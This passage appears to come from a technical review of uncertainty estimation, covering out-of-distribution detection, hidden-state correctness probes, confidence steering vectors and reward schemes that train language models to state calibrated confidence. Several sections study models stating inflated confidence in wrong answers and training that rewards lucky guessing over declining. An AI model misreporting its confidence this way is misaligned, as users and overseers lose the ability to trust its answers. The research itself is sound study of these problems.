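The three smoother networks do worse at detection in nearly every case. The only exception is the covariance ensemble on CIFAR-100, which keeps its AUROC with two of them. But adversarial training also lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points, and Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison mixes smoothness with feature quality. They attribute the worse detection to feature quality. That is plausible for the gap between the ordinary network and the smoother ones, but among the smoother ones, detection does not follow accuracy closely. On CIFAR-100, the certificates are even slightly better where accuracy is lower.

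There are two further reasons not to read this as evidence against bi-Lipschitz constraints. Smoothness is only the upper of the two limits in a bi-Lipschitz constraint, and it does not prevent feature collapse. The paper's ten seeds also vary only the readout, not the four downloaded networks, so its significance tests do not measure how much another network trained in the same way would differ.

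### Spectral normalization on its own

Gillis and colleagues therefore tested spectral normalization directly. They trained three versions of a small network with three convolutional layers on five of the CIFAR-10 classes: a plain one, one with spectral normalization, and one with both spectral normalization and a residual connection. The other five classes served as near unfamiliar inputs, and images of house numbers served as far ones. This time they retrained the network for each of the ten seeds. Accuracy was 80.2% for the plain version, 81.1% with spectral normalization, and 84.0% with both additions.

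The margin score in the table is another way to score an ensemble, based on how clearly its members favour the leading class. The paper also reports a third score, which differs from disagreement by at most 0.6 points in any cell.

| Readout | Near, plain | Near, normalized | Near, normalized + residual | Far, plain | Far, normalized | Far, normalized + residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | 45.6% | 47.3% | 50.5% | 30.5% | 31.5% | 20.2% |
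| Orthogonal ensemble, disagreement | 63.7% | 63.8% | 65.9% | 67.6% | 64.1% | 73.7% |
| Orthogonal ensemble, margin | 63.0% | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.9% | 70.3% | 77.0% |
| Covariance ensemble, disagreement | 57.7% | 59.3% | 63.2% | 54.4% | 57.6% | 62.8% |
| Covariance ensemble, margin | 59.5% | 61.2% | 63.5% | 60.1% | 65.1% | 67.0% |

Normalization alone improved the covariance ensemble by 2 to 5 points but did little for the orthogonal ensemble, whose disagreement score fell by 3.5 points on house numbers. That drop is about two standard errors, assuming the runs are independent. With the residual connection added, both ensembles improved on both kinds of unfamiliar input. The orthogonal ensemble gained 6.1 points on house numbers, which is nearly five standard errors.

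This looks like what the theory predicts, but the residual connection alone could have produced the whole gain, since residual connections make networks easier to train and accuracy rose by 3.8 points. The experiment has no version with a residual connection and no normalization. If that version had scored 73.7% on house numbers, normalization would have contributed nothing, whereas a score of 67.6% would have meant that the whole gain came from the combination. Gillis and colleagues call normalization a minor adjustment for the ensembles, but their data cannot separate its effect from that of the residual connection.

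The certificates' AUROC on house numbers worsened from 30.5% to 20.2%. An AUROC this far below 50% means the score usually rates house numbers as more familiar than the training classes. Reversing the score would give 79.8%, so the representation does contain information that distinguishes the two, but nobody can know to reverse it without examples of the unfamiliar inputs.

### Evidence that points to the readout

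A certificate's output can be large because the representation points in an unusual direction, or just because it is long. Gillis and colleagues give an example with a familiar input at (10, 0.5) and an unfamiliar one at (0.3, 0.3). Their components along the certificate are 0.5 and 0.3, so the familiar input gets the higher novelty score. Dividing each component by the length of its representation gives 0.05 and 0.71, which correctly ranks the unfamiliar input higher.

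On four frozen networks, this division raised the AUROC for near unfamiliar inputs by 16 to 18 points without any retraining. That is a larger effect than any version of spectral normalization had in the previous table. The division did not always help with far unfamiliar inputs. For house numbers, the score of a 10-layer WideResNet fell from 79.4% to 30.0%, because in that network the length of the representation was what distinguished them from familiar inputs.

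The covariance penalty had a better control than spectral normalization did. Gillis and colleagues compared ensembles with and without it on the same frozen 18-layer residual network, with the same number of output layers and the same extra layer in each. The penalty raised AUROC from 72.5% to 85.8% on near inputs and from 75.8% to 91.2% on far ones. When they varied its strength, detection was best at a moderate value and fell sharply at higher ones. These results are good evidence that the penalty caused the gain over the unpenalised ensemble.

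But the maximum softmax probability of the same frozen network scored 85.9% and 90.9%, and a nearest-neighbour distance scored 88.7% and 93.4%. The penalty fixed a weakness that the ensemble had introduced. An ablation can show that a component helps within a method, but judging whether the method is worth using for detection requires a comparison with simple baselines.

### A better backbone as the rival explanation

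The quality of the backbone (the layers that compute the representation) is probably the most serious rival explanation. When Gillis and colleagues replaced their small network with a 10-layer WideResNet, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 93.5%. AUROC on house numbers rose from 22.3% to 79.2% for the certificates and from 68.5% to 86.9% for the orthogonal ensemble. Neither readout was changed, and the representation was not constrained.

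Pretraining can have a similar effect on calibration. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that starting from a pretrained network at least halved the calibration error on every dataset tested, compared with training from scratch. If researchers pretrained only the constrained model, they would attribute this improvement to the constraint. DCU's lead over the other methods that Postels and colleagues compared has this problem. DCU had long preliminary training with extensive data augmentation, to which Postels and colleagues attribute its higher accuracy.

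Pretraining does not always improve calibration, however. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) compared networks for systems of atoms trained only on high-accuracy data with networks first trained on lower-accuracy data. The pretrained networks ranked their errors better from the first epoch. But on one kind of unfamiliar data, the calibration error of their estimates of data noise reached about 80 within 100 epochs, compared with about 14 after 300 epochs without pretraining. The ranking of errors could keep improving while calibration got worse. Choosing the final checkpoint by accuracy alone may therefore unintentionally favour one version of a model on one measure.

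Researchers can control for the backbone by saving checkpoints throughout training and comparing the constrained and unconstrained networks at equal accuracy. This comparison can hide a real benefit if the constraint improves detection by improving accuracy, so the results should also include the comparison at the end of training. The unconstrained network also has to be retrained within each experiment. Gillis and colleagues' plain small network had a certificate score of 22.3% on house numbers in one experiment and 30.5% in another. That difference is larger than many published gains.

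### Reading the results

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| With the same architecture and readout, the constrained network wins in nearly every pair of runs | The constraint works |
| Distances between representations change as intended, and the gain grows with the strength of the constraint until accuracy suffers | The constraint works |
| The gain remains at equal accuracy, for near and far inputs, including a source that nobody used for tuning | The constraint works |
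| The new score does just as well on the unconstrained network | The readout |
| Two methods with the same constraint get very different results on the same backbone | The readout |
| AUROC is far below 50% | The readout, which misreads information that is present |
| Residual connections or pretraining give the same gain without the constraint | The backbone |
| Accuracy rises along with detection, and the gain vanishes at equal accuracy | The backbone |
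| The gain appears on house numbers but not on new classes of similar photographs | The choice of test set |
| Error detection is good across all levels of corruption together but near chance within each | The choice of test set |
| The difference changes sign from seed to seed | Chance |

<!-- Editor's note: the KAIST noise warm-up study is left out. The journal page was refused as "not to be used", with an instruction not to look for it elsewhere, and I took that to cover the preprint and the press release as well. Backbone quality and pretraining serve as the rival explanation instead. The ablation by Charpentier et al. is also missing, because it was not among the pages supplied. -->

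## What a language model's hidden states reveal about its confidence

The methods described so far start from a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it has no such list on which to base a constraint. Most researchers have therefore not changed how language models are trained, and have looked for signs of confidence in the models' existing representations, usually called hidden states.

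### Why class codes and distances do not carry over

TAC needs a code for every possible answer. Monteiro and colleagues could assign codes to 150 kinds of request, but nobody can list in advance every answer to "Why did the bridge collapse?". Each token could have its own code, since the vocabulary is finite. But these codes would only show whether the network's activity fits the next token, which may be a word like "the", and not whether the finished answer is true.

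Distance-based scores need a boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which is hard to draw for a model trained on a large part of the internet. For many questions, an input's familiarity also doesn't show whether the model can answer correctly. "What was the name of Einstein's first teacher?" consists of common words and a famous name, so its representation may be close to those of many training sentences, yet the model may never have learned the answer. A model can also correctly add two long numbers that never appeared together in its training data.

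### Uncertainty about the next token and about the truth

Multiplying a language model's next-token probabilities along an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. Suppose that, when asked for the capital of France, a model writes "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 35% of the time and "The capital is Paris" 25% of the time. No wording reaches 50%, although the model always gives the same, correct answer. A model can also assign 95% probability to a false claim because most texts repeat it.

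In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) point out that none of the quantities a model computes while generating an answer is the probability that the whole answer is correct. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that training a model to predict the next word creates statistical pressure towards confident falsehoods.

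Token probabilities are still useful when the answer is short and easy to locate. Alves and Vermeersch tested a two-billion-parameter model, mostly on questions whose answers appear in a given passage. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens detected errors with an AUROC of 80%, but the average over the whole output, including formatting and a longer explanation, reached only 64%. Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this difficulty because the model only has to write a number from 1 to 4, and the probability of that token is the probability of the answer.

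### Building a correctness probe

A correctness probe is a small classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether the model's answer is right. Building one takes five steps:

1. Put many questions with known answers to the model and save its responses.
2. Label each response right or wrong, often with a second language model as the grader.
3. Record the hidden state h from one layer at one position in the text.
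4. Fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that σ(w · h + b), where σ is the sigmoid function, predicts the labels. A penalty on large weights limits overfitting.
5. Choose the layer on held-out questions, then test the probe on new questions and on other datasets.

A probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the question can use only the question and whatever the model has already retrieved, while one that reads it after the answer can also use the answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared both positions in five open models and found lower calibration error after the answer in most layers. The middle layers gave the best results, and calibration often got worse in layers near the output.

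*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that labelling answers with simple rules can create an apparent signal that persists even when the probe is tested on other data. For instance, if a rule tends to mark long answers wrong, a probe can predict the labels by detecting length.

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure with two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They trained the probe on answers to 10,000 TriviaQA trivia questions, using the last token before the answer. A third model graded the answers, and the researchers checked 700 grades by hand.

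### Probes compared with stated confidence

Xi and colleagues then compared the probe with the confidence score from 1 to 100 that the model wrote after its answer. The table gives results for Qwen3-14B on 1,000 questions per dataset, with ten answers to each question. They trained the probe only on the first dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
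| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 52.9% | 1.4% |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 43.6% | 7.8% |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 66.1% | 7.5% |

These gaps somewhat exaggerate the probe's advantage. The probe learned how often the model is right from thousands of labels, while the stated confidence was not corrected using any. A low ECE is also easy to reach when nearly every answer is wrong. On SimpleQA-Verified, always stating a confidence of zero would give an ECE of 6.6%, slightly better than the probe's.

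AUROC is a fairer measure here because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. For Qwen3-14B, the probe raised AUROC from 81.2% to 91.3% on EntityQuestions and from 70.5% to 82.6% on NQ-open. But for Ministral-3-8B on SimpleQA-Verified, the probe reached only 62.8%, compared with 53.1% for stated confidence.

Other studies mostly agree. Kale tested probes on nine datasets, using the best layer for each model. On factual and logical questions, the probe's ECE was 17 to 20 points lower than that of stated confidence, and its AUROC was 9 to 15 points higher. On mathematics, the probe improved ECE by only 1 to 6 points and AUROC by 5 to 7 points. Kale could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only on stated confidence, because their owners do not give access to the hidden states.

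*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model that predicts future events. When the model stated a probability of 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and at 0.75 it was right 44% of the time. A probe that read the model's hidden states had an expected calibration error of 4.4%, compared with 9.3% for the model's stated confidence. The probe was also better calibrated on questions from two news sources outside the training data.

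Alves and Vermeersch found the opposite for calibration. Their probe had an ECE of 22%, while the confidence the model stated with its answer had an ECE of 7%. But the stated scores resembled those of the frequency model in the first section. Nearly all were high, about 80% of the answers were right, and the scores took only eight values across 10,705 answers.

The probe was far more useful for deciding when to decline. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted 76% of the right answers, and 95% of the answers it accepted were right. With ω = 4, the value V from the first section is then about 0.49 per question, compared with about 0.05 for accepting every answer.

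Alves and Vermeersch also trained classifiers on the probe's labels but gave them only the text of the passage, question and answer, a control that most comparisons lack. The best classifier reached an AUROC of 80%, while the probe reached about 88%. The labels and the text therefore account for most of the probe's success, and the hidden state adds about eight points. This result comes from one small model on one kind of question, and 98.5% of the test answers came from a single dataset.

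### Difficulty or knowledge

A probe can score well without any information about whether a particular answer is right. Suppose a model gets 90% of the easy questions in a test right and 30% of the hard ones, and the test has equal numbers of each. A probe that only tells easy questions from hard ones can output 0.9 for the easy ones and 0.3 for the hard ones. It is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is 81%. But if the model answers the same question twice, once correctly and once incorrectly, this probe gives both answers the same score.

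*Learning More from Less* (2026) cites earlier studies in which researchers estimated a question's difficulty directly from hidden states. Xi and colleagues tested how much their probe depends on differences between questions. When they compared right and wrong answers to the same question, its AUROC fell to 65.0% for Qwen3-14B and 63.7% for Ministral-3-8B. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as choosing the model's most frequent answer. They conclude that the probe mainly separates questions the model can answer from those it cannot.

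Even that separation may not come from the model's own knowledge, because different models tend to fail on the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* by giving the same questions to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. To predict whether Qwen would answer correctly, for example, they trained one probe on Qwen's own hidden states and another on Llama's.

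On the full test sets, the model's own hidden states had little or no advantage. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe that predicted Llama's success would usually predict Qwen's too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, without retraining the probes. On these, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematical ones.

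The factual result is good evidence that hidden states contain some information specific to the model. The effect appeared in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, and it grew from the early to middle layers onwards, as expected if it reflects the retrieval of facts. But it explains only a small part of the probes' apparent success in an ordinary test. All the probes were much less accurate on these disputed questions than on the full test sets.

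*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that adding hidden states did not clearly improve a simpler predictor of correctness, which used features of the prompt such as its subject and category of difficulty. Adding the hidden state raised accuracy by 2.4 points on all questions and lowered it by 2.5 points on questions about obscure subjects, and both changes are within the noise. The paper suggests that a model must have some internal state corresponding to its decision to refuse, but need not represent whether its answer is correct, because that depends on the world.

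*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* found that ten simple features of the visible answer text match or beat hidden-state probes in ordinary generation. For a clearer test, the researchers described an ant moving across a grid and asked the model to judge a proposed final position. They chose incorrect positions that could be identified only by following the path. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output scored 0.59 (chance is 0.50). On long paths, which the model could not follow, the probe's score fell to 0.58. Hidden states can therefore contain information that the output does not show, but demonstrating this requires a test that rules out shortcuts.

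*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states from early in a model's reasoning could separate two answers to the same question. When the test compared answers to different questions, the hidden states added little information beyond question difficulty, answer length and token probability. The within-question result is more favourable than Xi and colleagues' weak results, but the two studies used different models and tasks, so it is unclear how general either finding is.

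### Does internal confidence affect what the model does?

A probe can show that information is present, but not whether the model uses it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, tested whether a model's confidence affects its behaviour. The study turned short factual questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and put the same 1,000 questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B in several phases.

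In Phase 1, the model had to choose one of the four options for each question. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right. To measure the model's confidence, Kumaran and colleagues took the softmax probability of its choice and corrected it by temperature scaling on 1,000 other questions. In a separate step, they showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

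In phase 2, the prompt included a fifth option for declining to answer and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic curve that predicted each decision from the confidence measured in phase 1. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 percentage points, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. Confidence was a far better predictor of the decision than question difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text or the question's wording.

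However, GPT-4o was not very good at choosing which questions to decline. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. Assuming its answers would otherwise have stayed the same, about 60% of those it withheld would have been right. At the penalty ω = 4, its value V is about −0.24, so declining every question would have been better. Its choices beat both always answering and always declining only if ω is between about 1.5 and 2.2.

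**Phase 3: changing the internal state.** This phase used only Gemma 3, because it required access to the activations. Kumaran and colleagues took 25 correctly answered questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to declining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. The result is a direction, called a steering vector, which they added to or subtracted from the activations while the model processed 500 other questions:

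new activations = old activations + α × steering vector

Without steering, Gemma 3 declined 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the answered questions was 59.2% with the low-confidence steering and 53.7% with the high-confidence steering. In a statistical analysis, a shift of probability between the real answers and the option to decline accounted for 67% of the effect, and a change in how readily the model declined at a given confidence accounted for 26%.

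The steering result shows that this direction influences the decision, but does not necessarily show that it represents an estimate of being right. Kumaran and colleagues chose the two groups partly by the probability of declining, so the vector may contain a tendency to decline as well as confidence. The 67% figure has a similar weakness, because the probability of the fifth option is part of the supposed cause and also determines the outcome.

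A follow-up, Kumaran's *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), partly answers this objection. Kumaran extracted a direction from Gemma 4's activations recorded before the model had the option to decline. Steering along that direction still changed how often the model declined.

**Phase 4: changing the rule.** The prompt told the model to decline whenever its confidence was below a threshold T, which the researchers varied from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would switch from answering to declining when T equalled its confidence. GPT-4o switched at about

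T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

When the threshold T was 46%, the model was as likely to decline as to answer at a confidence of 80%. It broadly followed the rule but declined far too often. The original prompt had little effect on Gemma 3, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that made it decline most often at a threshold of 100%.

The confidence that affects these decisions is not very accurate. In Gemma 3, probes on the activations just before the answer explained 58% of the variance in corrected softmax confidence and 39% in verbal confidence. The probes separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 59%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the decision depends on internal confidence signals rather than special access to the truth.

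### What drives refusals and inflated confidence

Anthropic reported in 2025 that one of its Claude models has a default "can't answer" response, which internal features suppress when they respond to a familiar name. This mechanism is useful as long as known names go with known facts. It would fail on the question about Einstein's first teacher, where the name is familiar but the fact may not be. A correctness probe could also easily pick up this kind of name-recognition signal, which would mislead it on the same questions.

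Stated confidence seems to depend on other components. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied two models with three billion parameters each, from the Qwen and Llama families. The model first answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. As an internal measure of high confidence, the researchers used

average logit of six high ratings − average logit of six low ratings

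They then replaced the model's wrong answer with the true one, left the rest of the prompt unchanged, and looked for cases where the stated confidence fell sharply. In these cases, the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the true one. They compared activations for the two prompts to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the difference in confidence.

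Fewer than 1% of the connections accounted for most of the effect. Removing the 3,000 most important ones eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. The important components were mostly in the middle and late layers, and at least eight of the top ten were the same across datasets. Because Zhao and colleagues searched only among cases with a sharp fall in confidence, the circuit may not explain every kind of overconfidence.

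Intervening on the top ten components improved calibration over the whole dataset, not just in the selected cases. On PopQA questions, steering reduced ECE from 49.2% to 11.1% for the Qwen model and from 57.0% to 2.0% for the Llama model. The Llama result is less impressive than it looks, because slightly weaker steering gave a better Brier score (0.146 compared with 0.161) despite a higher ECE of 6.3%. The extra steering therefore brought average confidence closer to average accuracy but probably made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart by confidence.

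A model could contain useful information about its accuracy and still state the wrong confidence rating if separate components produce that rating. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one probe to predict a model's accuracy on a question and another to predict its stated confidence. Both probes worked, but their weight vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04. Steering the Llama model along a direction for stated confidence moved its average rating on mathematics questions from 18% to 86%.

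Miao and Ungar take this as evidence that the model represents accuracy and stated confidence separately. The steering results support a distinct direction for stated confidence, but the perpendicular weight vectors are weak evidence, because almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Two perpendicular probes can also give similar scores if the activations they measure rise and fall together. In the earlier Mahalanobis example, the coordinate axes are perpendicular, but the coordinates have a correlation of 0.8.

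The prompt also affects how closely the directions for confidence and accuracy align. Their cosine was as high as +0.26 when the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, and as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated itself in one response. Asking for the rating in a separate step may therefore help.

### A signal that no training target protects

A correctness probe leaves the model unchanged, unlike TAC's losses or spectral normalization, and uses whatever information next-word prediction and later training happened to produce. If an update to the model moves or weakens that information, the usual training loss does not counter the change, and someone has to fit and test the probe again.

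Even a change in how the model generates text can move the best position for a probe. When Xi and colleagues sampled more varied answers from Ministral-3-8B and chose the position again on new validation data, the best one moved from layer 20 to layer 24. But Miao and Ungar found that steering vectors taken from models before instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, still shifted stated confidence in the tuned models.

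TriviaQA, EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA-Verified all ask for short facts, so moving a probe to a new subject is a harder test than moving it between these datasets. When Xi and colleagues applied their trivia probe to mathematics problems, it still ranked answers usefully, but its scores no longer worked as probabilities. Alves and Vermeersch describe their probe's transfer to six other question-answering datasets as modest. On the 164 test questions about common misconceptions, where the model had no passage to consult, the probe's AUROC was only 62%.

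One reason may be that the signal depends on the form of the answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work that found the signal was concentrated in the exact answer tokens and carried over poorly to other datasets. The paper also tracked a frozen probe's score through conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and found that the score moved with the answer the model kept. A high score may then partly reflect the model's commitment to an answer, which can be strong even when the answer is false.

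Anyone who wants to use a probe on medical questions, for example, should label a sample of the model's answers to such questions and measure the probe's calibration and AUROC on them. They should also compare the probe with predictors based on question difficulty, answer length and token probability. If the probe will be used to choose between several answers to one question, the test also needs pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, because a probe with a high AUROC across questions may not distinguish between answers to the same one.

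## Training a language model to report when it is likely to be wrong

People who can only send a model text and read its reply cannot use a probe, so the reply itself has to contain a useful confidence score. Researchers have tried to train models to state one by rewarding accurate scores or by using a probe's scores as training targets. Others have intervened directly on the model components that produce the score.

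### Why ordinary training encourages guessing

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that most tests of language models reward guessing because they give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. The first declines the other 400, while the second guesses and gets 40 of them right. A test that counts only right answers sets the penalty ω from the first section to zero, so the second model wins by 64% to 60%, although it gave 360 wrong answers and the first gave none. If the test subtracted one point for each wrong answer, the first model would win by 600 points to 280.

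Training often has the same flaw. In the reinforcement learning used for many reasoning models, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions with correct answers more likely. Xi and colleagues point out that a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a confident right answer, and that declining to answer is penalized as much as an error.

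*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes training Qwen3-8B in this way on mathematics problems. The model's accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 59.3% to 64.2%, but the expected calibration error (ECE) of its stated confidence fell only from 34.4% to 31.5%. On eight benchmarks of general questions, ECE rose from 46.9% to 51.5%.

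### Rewarding an accurate number

A method called RLCR adds a penalty for inaccurate confidence to the reward. If c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the response earns

reward = z − (c − z)²

The second term is the Brier score from the first section. For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)²

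which is highest at c = p. A model that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 on average by stating 70%. It would earn 0.45 by stating 50% or 90%, and 0.40 by stating 100%.

The penalty has to be squared. If a model is right 70% of the time, the plain difference |c − z| averages 0.7(1 − c) + 0.3c = 0.7 − 0.4c, so the model would do best by always stating 100% confidence. The reward for being right is also needed, because with the penalty alone a model could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers and stating 0%. With both terms, the best possible average score is p², which rises with accuracy.

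Rewarding Doubt, presented at ICLR 2026, also uses a proper scoring rule, but it starts from a model that has already had reinforcement learning for correct answers and trains only the confidence. ConfTuner, from 2025, doesn't use reinforcement learning. Its loss is the average Brier score over the numbers the model could write as its confidence, weighted by the probability the model gives each number. If the answer is wrong and the model puts 60% on "90" and 40% on "50", the loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25, or about 0.59.

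Wang and colleagues compared the two reinforcement-learning methods on the same model, again training only on mathematics.

| Training | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 34.4% | 71.9% | 46.9% | 65.7% |
| Correct answers only | 64.2% | 31.5% | 73.2% | 51.5% | 64.2% |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 14.5% | 82.4% | 31.2% | 69.4% |
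| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6% | 16.9% | 81.1% | 24.0% | 69.9% |

Both methods cut the calibration error on mathematics by about half without lowering accuracy. The improvement on general questions is smaller, and an ECE of 24% is still far too high to treat the model's confidence as a probability.

### A model cannot learn from numbers it never states

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the remaining error to the confidence levels that models state before this training. They sampled ten responses per question from each of three models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 50%, and most had one of a few high values, even when the answer was wrong.

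Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model produces. For each possible confidence value, the average push on its logit is

probability of the value × (its expected reward − average expected reward)

Suppose a model is right on 40% of a certain kind of question, and it states 95% confidence in 98 of 100 responses and 40% in the other two. The expected Brier scores are 0.54 for stating 95% and 0.24 for stating 40%, so 40% is much better. But training pushes the model towards 40% with a strength of only 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.006. If the model stated both numbers equally often, the push would be about 13 times as strong. And if training compares eight responses at a time, 85% of these groups will contain no response that states 40%.

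The training results fit this explanation. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's average confidence was only 9.7% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, although its accuracy was 39.1% lower. Wang and colleagues also report that AUROC did not rise during training, but this seems to conflict with their test results, in which RLCR's AUROC on mathematics is about ten points above the untrained model's.

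Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 50 responses to each question and calculate the share q that are right.
2. Give each response a target confidence of 0.5q + 0.5z. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 80% for the right ones and 30% for the wrong ones. These still average 60%, the true success rate.
3. Select equal numbers of responses for each target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0% or 100%.
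4. Train the model to reproduce the target confidence on all responses, but the reasoning and answer only on the right ones, so that it does not learn from wrong solutions.

Starting RLCR from this model lowered ECE from 14.5% to 8.6% on mathematics and from 31.2% to 18.2% on general questions. All five reinforcement-learning methods in the study improved in both ECE and AUROC. The supervised round alone was not enough, since it lowered AUROC on general questions from 65.7% to 61.2%.

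### The format of the question

The format of the stated confidence also matters. Wang and colleagues used RLCR to train Qwen3-8B to state its confidence as "low", "medium" or "high", as a whole number from 0 to 9, or as a probability. With finer scales, the model's confidence better separated correct answers from wrong ones. On mathematics, AUROC was 73.6% with the three words, 79.0% with whole numbers and 81.8% with probabilities. But on general questions, calibration was best with the words (ECE of 24.1%) and worst with probabilities (32.8%). CalibSFT helped with every format and removed most of the finer scales' disadvantage in calibration.

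A model without such training may give inconsistent confidence scores when the prompt format changes. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of just 0.126 between scores from two prompt formats, below the 0.60 required by its hypothesis that stated confidence is a stable property of a model. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that switching between equivalent prompts about the same answer could move the score across a decision threshold. Someone who sets a threshold with one prompt therefore has to keep using that prompt.

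A model's confidence scores can also be inconsistent with each other. If only one of four options can be right, the scores for all four should add up to 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the average total was 135% to 243%, depending on the method, when the prompt presented the answer as the user's, and 198% to 315% when it presented the answer as the model's own. A model may therefore be less confident in the same answer when it appears to be someone else's.

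### Using a probe as the teacher

The methods so far train on noisy labels of whether each answer was right. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, each attempt still receives a label of 1 or 0. A correctness probe instead gives a graded score, such as 0.7, and researchers have used these scores as training targets in two different ways.

Kale leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small separate predictor. A probe does better after the answer than before it, but its score then comes too late to avoid the computation of generating the answer. Kale therefore trains a probe on the hidden states after the answer, then fits a linear model to predict the probe's scores from the hidden states before the answer. This predictor can be used, for example, to decide whether to look up documents before the model starts writing. Using the post-answer probe instead takes 2.2 to 2.5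 times as much computation.

The table shows the average AUROC for five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

| Questions | Probe before the answer | Kale's predictor | Probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 69.6% | 73.1% | 75.6% |
| Logical | 62.8% | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| Mathematical | 63.4% | 65.2% | 66.8% |

In these averages, the predictor closes between 53% and 72% of the gap between the two probes. Kale reports 32% to 66%, perhaps because Kale averaged over the models separately. The predictor also worked on other datasets of the same kind, but much less well on different kinds of task, such as when Kale moved it from factual questions to mathematics.

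Kale also reports that the predictor needs very little data. With 25 training examples, it had a lower calibration error than an ordinary pre-answer probe trained on 25. This comparison makes the predictor look more data-efficient than it is, because its teacher had learned from the full training set and the predictor therefore benefited indirectly from far more than 25 labels.

Xi and colleagues change the language model itself, so that the stated number carries the probe's information. They call the method probe-guided self-distillation, or Probe-SD:

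1. The model writes 20 responses to each training question from TriviaQA, each with a stated confidence.
2. The probe scores each response.
3. A program replaces the stated confidence with the probe's score, both at the end and wherever the reasoning mentions a number.
4. A second model checks that the wording still fits the new number, so that "definitely true" does not appear beside a confidence of 35.
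5. Xi and colleagues train the base version of the model, from before it learned to follow instructions, on 10,000 of the edited responses.

One question was which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. Qwen3-14B answered York with a confidence of 85, but the right answer is Glasgow. The probe scored this answer 0.665, so the edited response still says York but lowers the confidence to 66. A variant called Probe-SD-Q gives every response to a question the average of that question's 20 probe scores, because the probe is poor at telling apart different answers to the same question.

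The table gives results for Qwen3-14B. Training used only TriviaQA, and the last two columns are averages over EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA-Verified.

| Source of the confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the original model | 17.8% | 82.5% | 54.2% | 71.5% |
| The same, recalibrated on TriviaQA | 1.3% | 82.5% | 27.4% | 71.4% |
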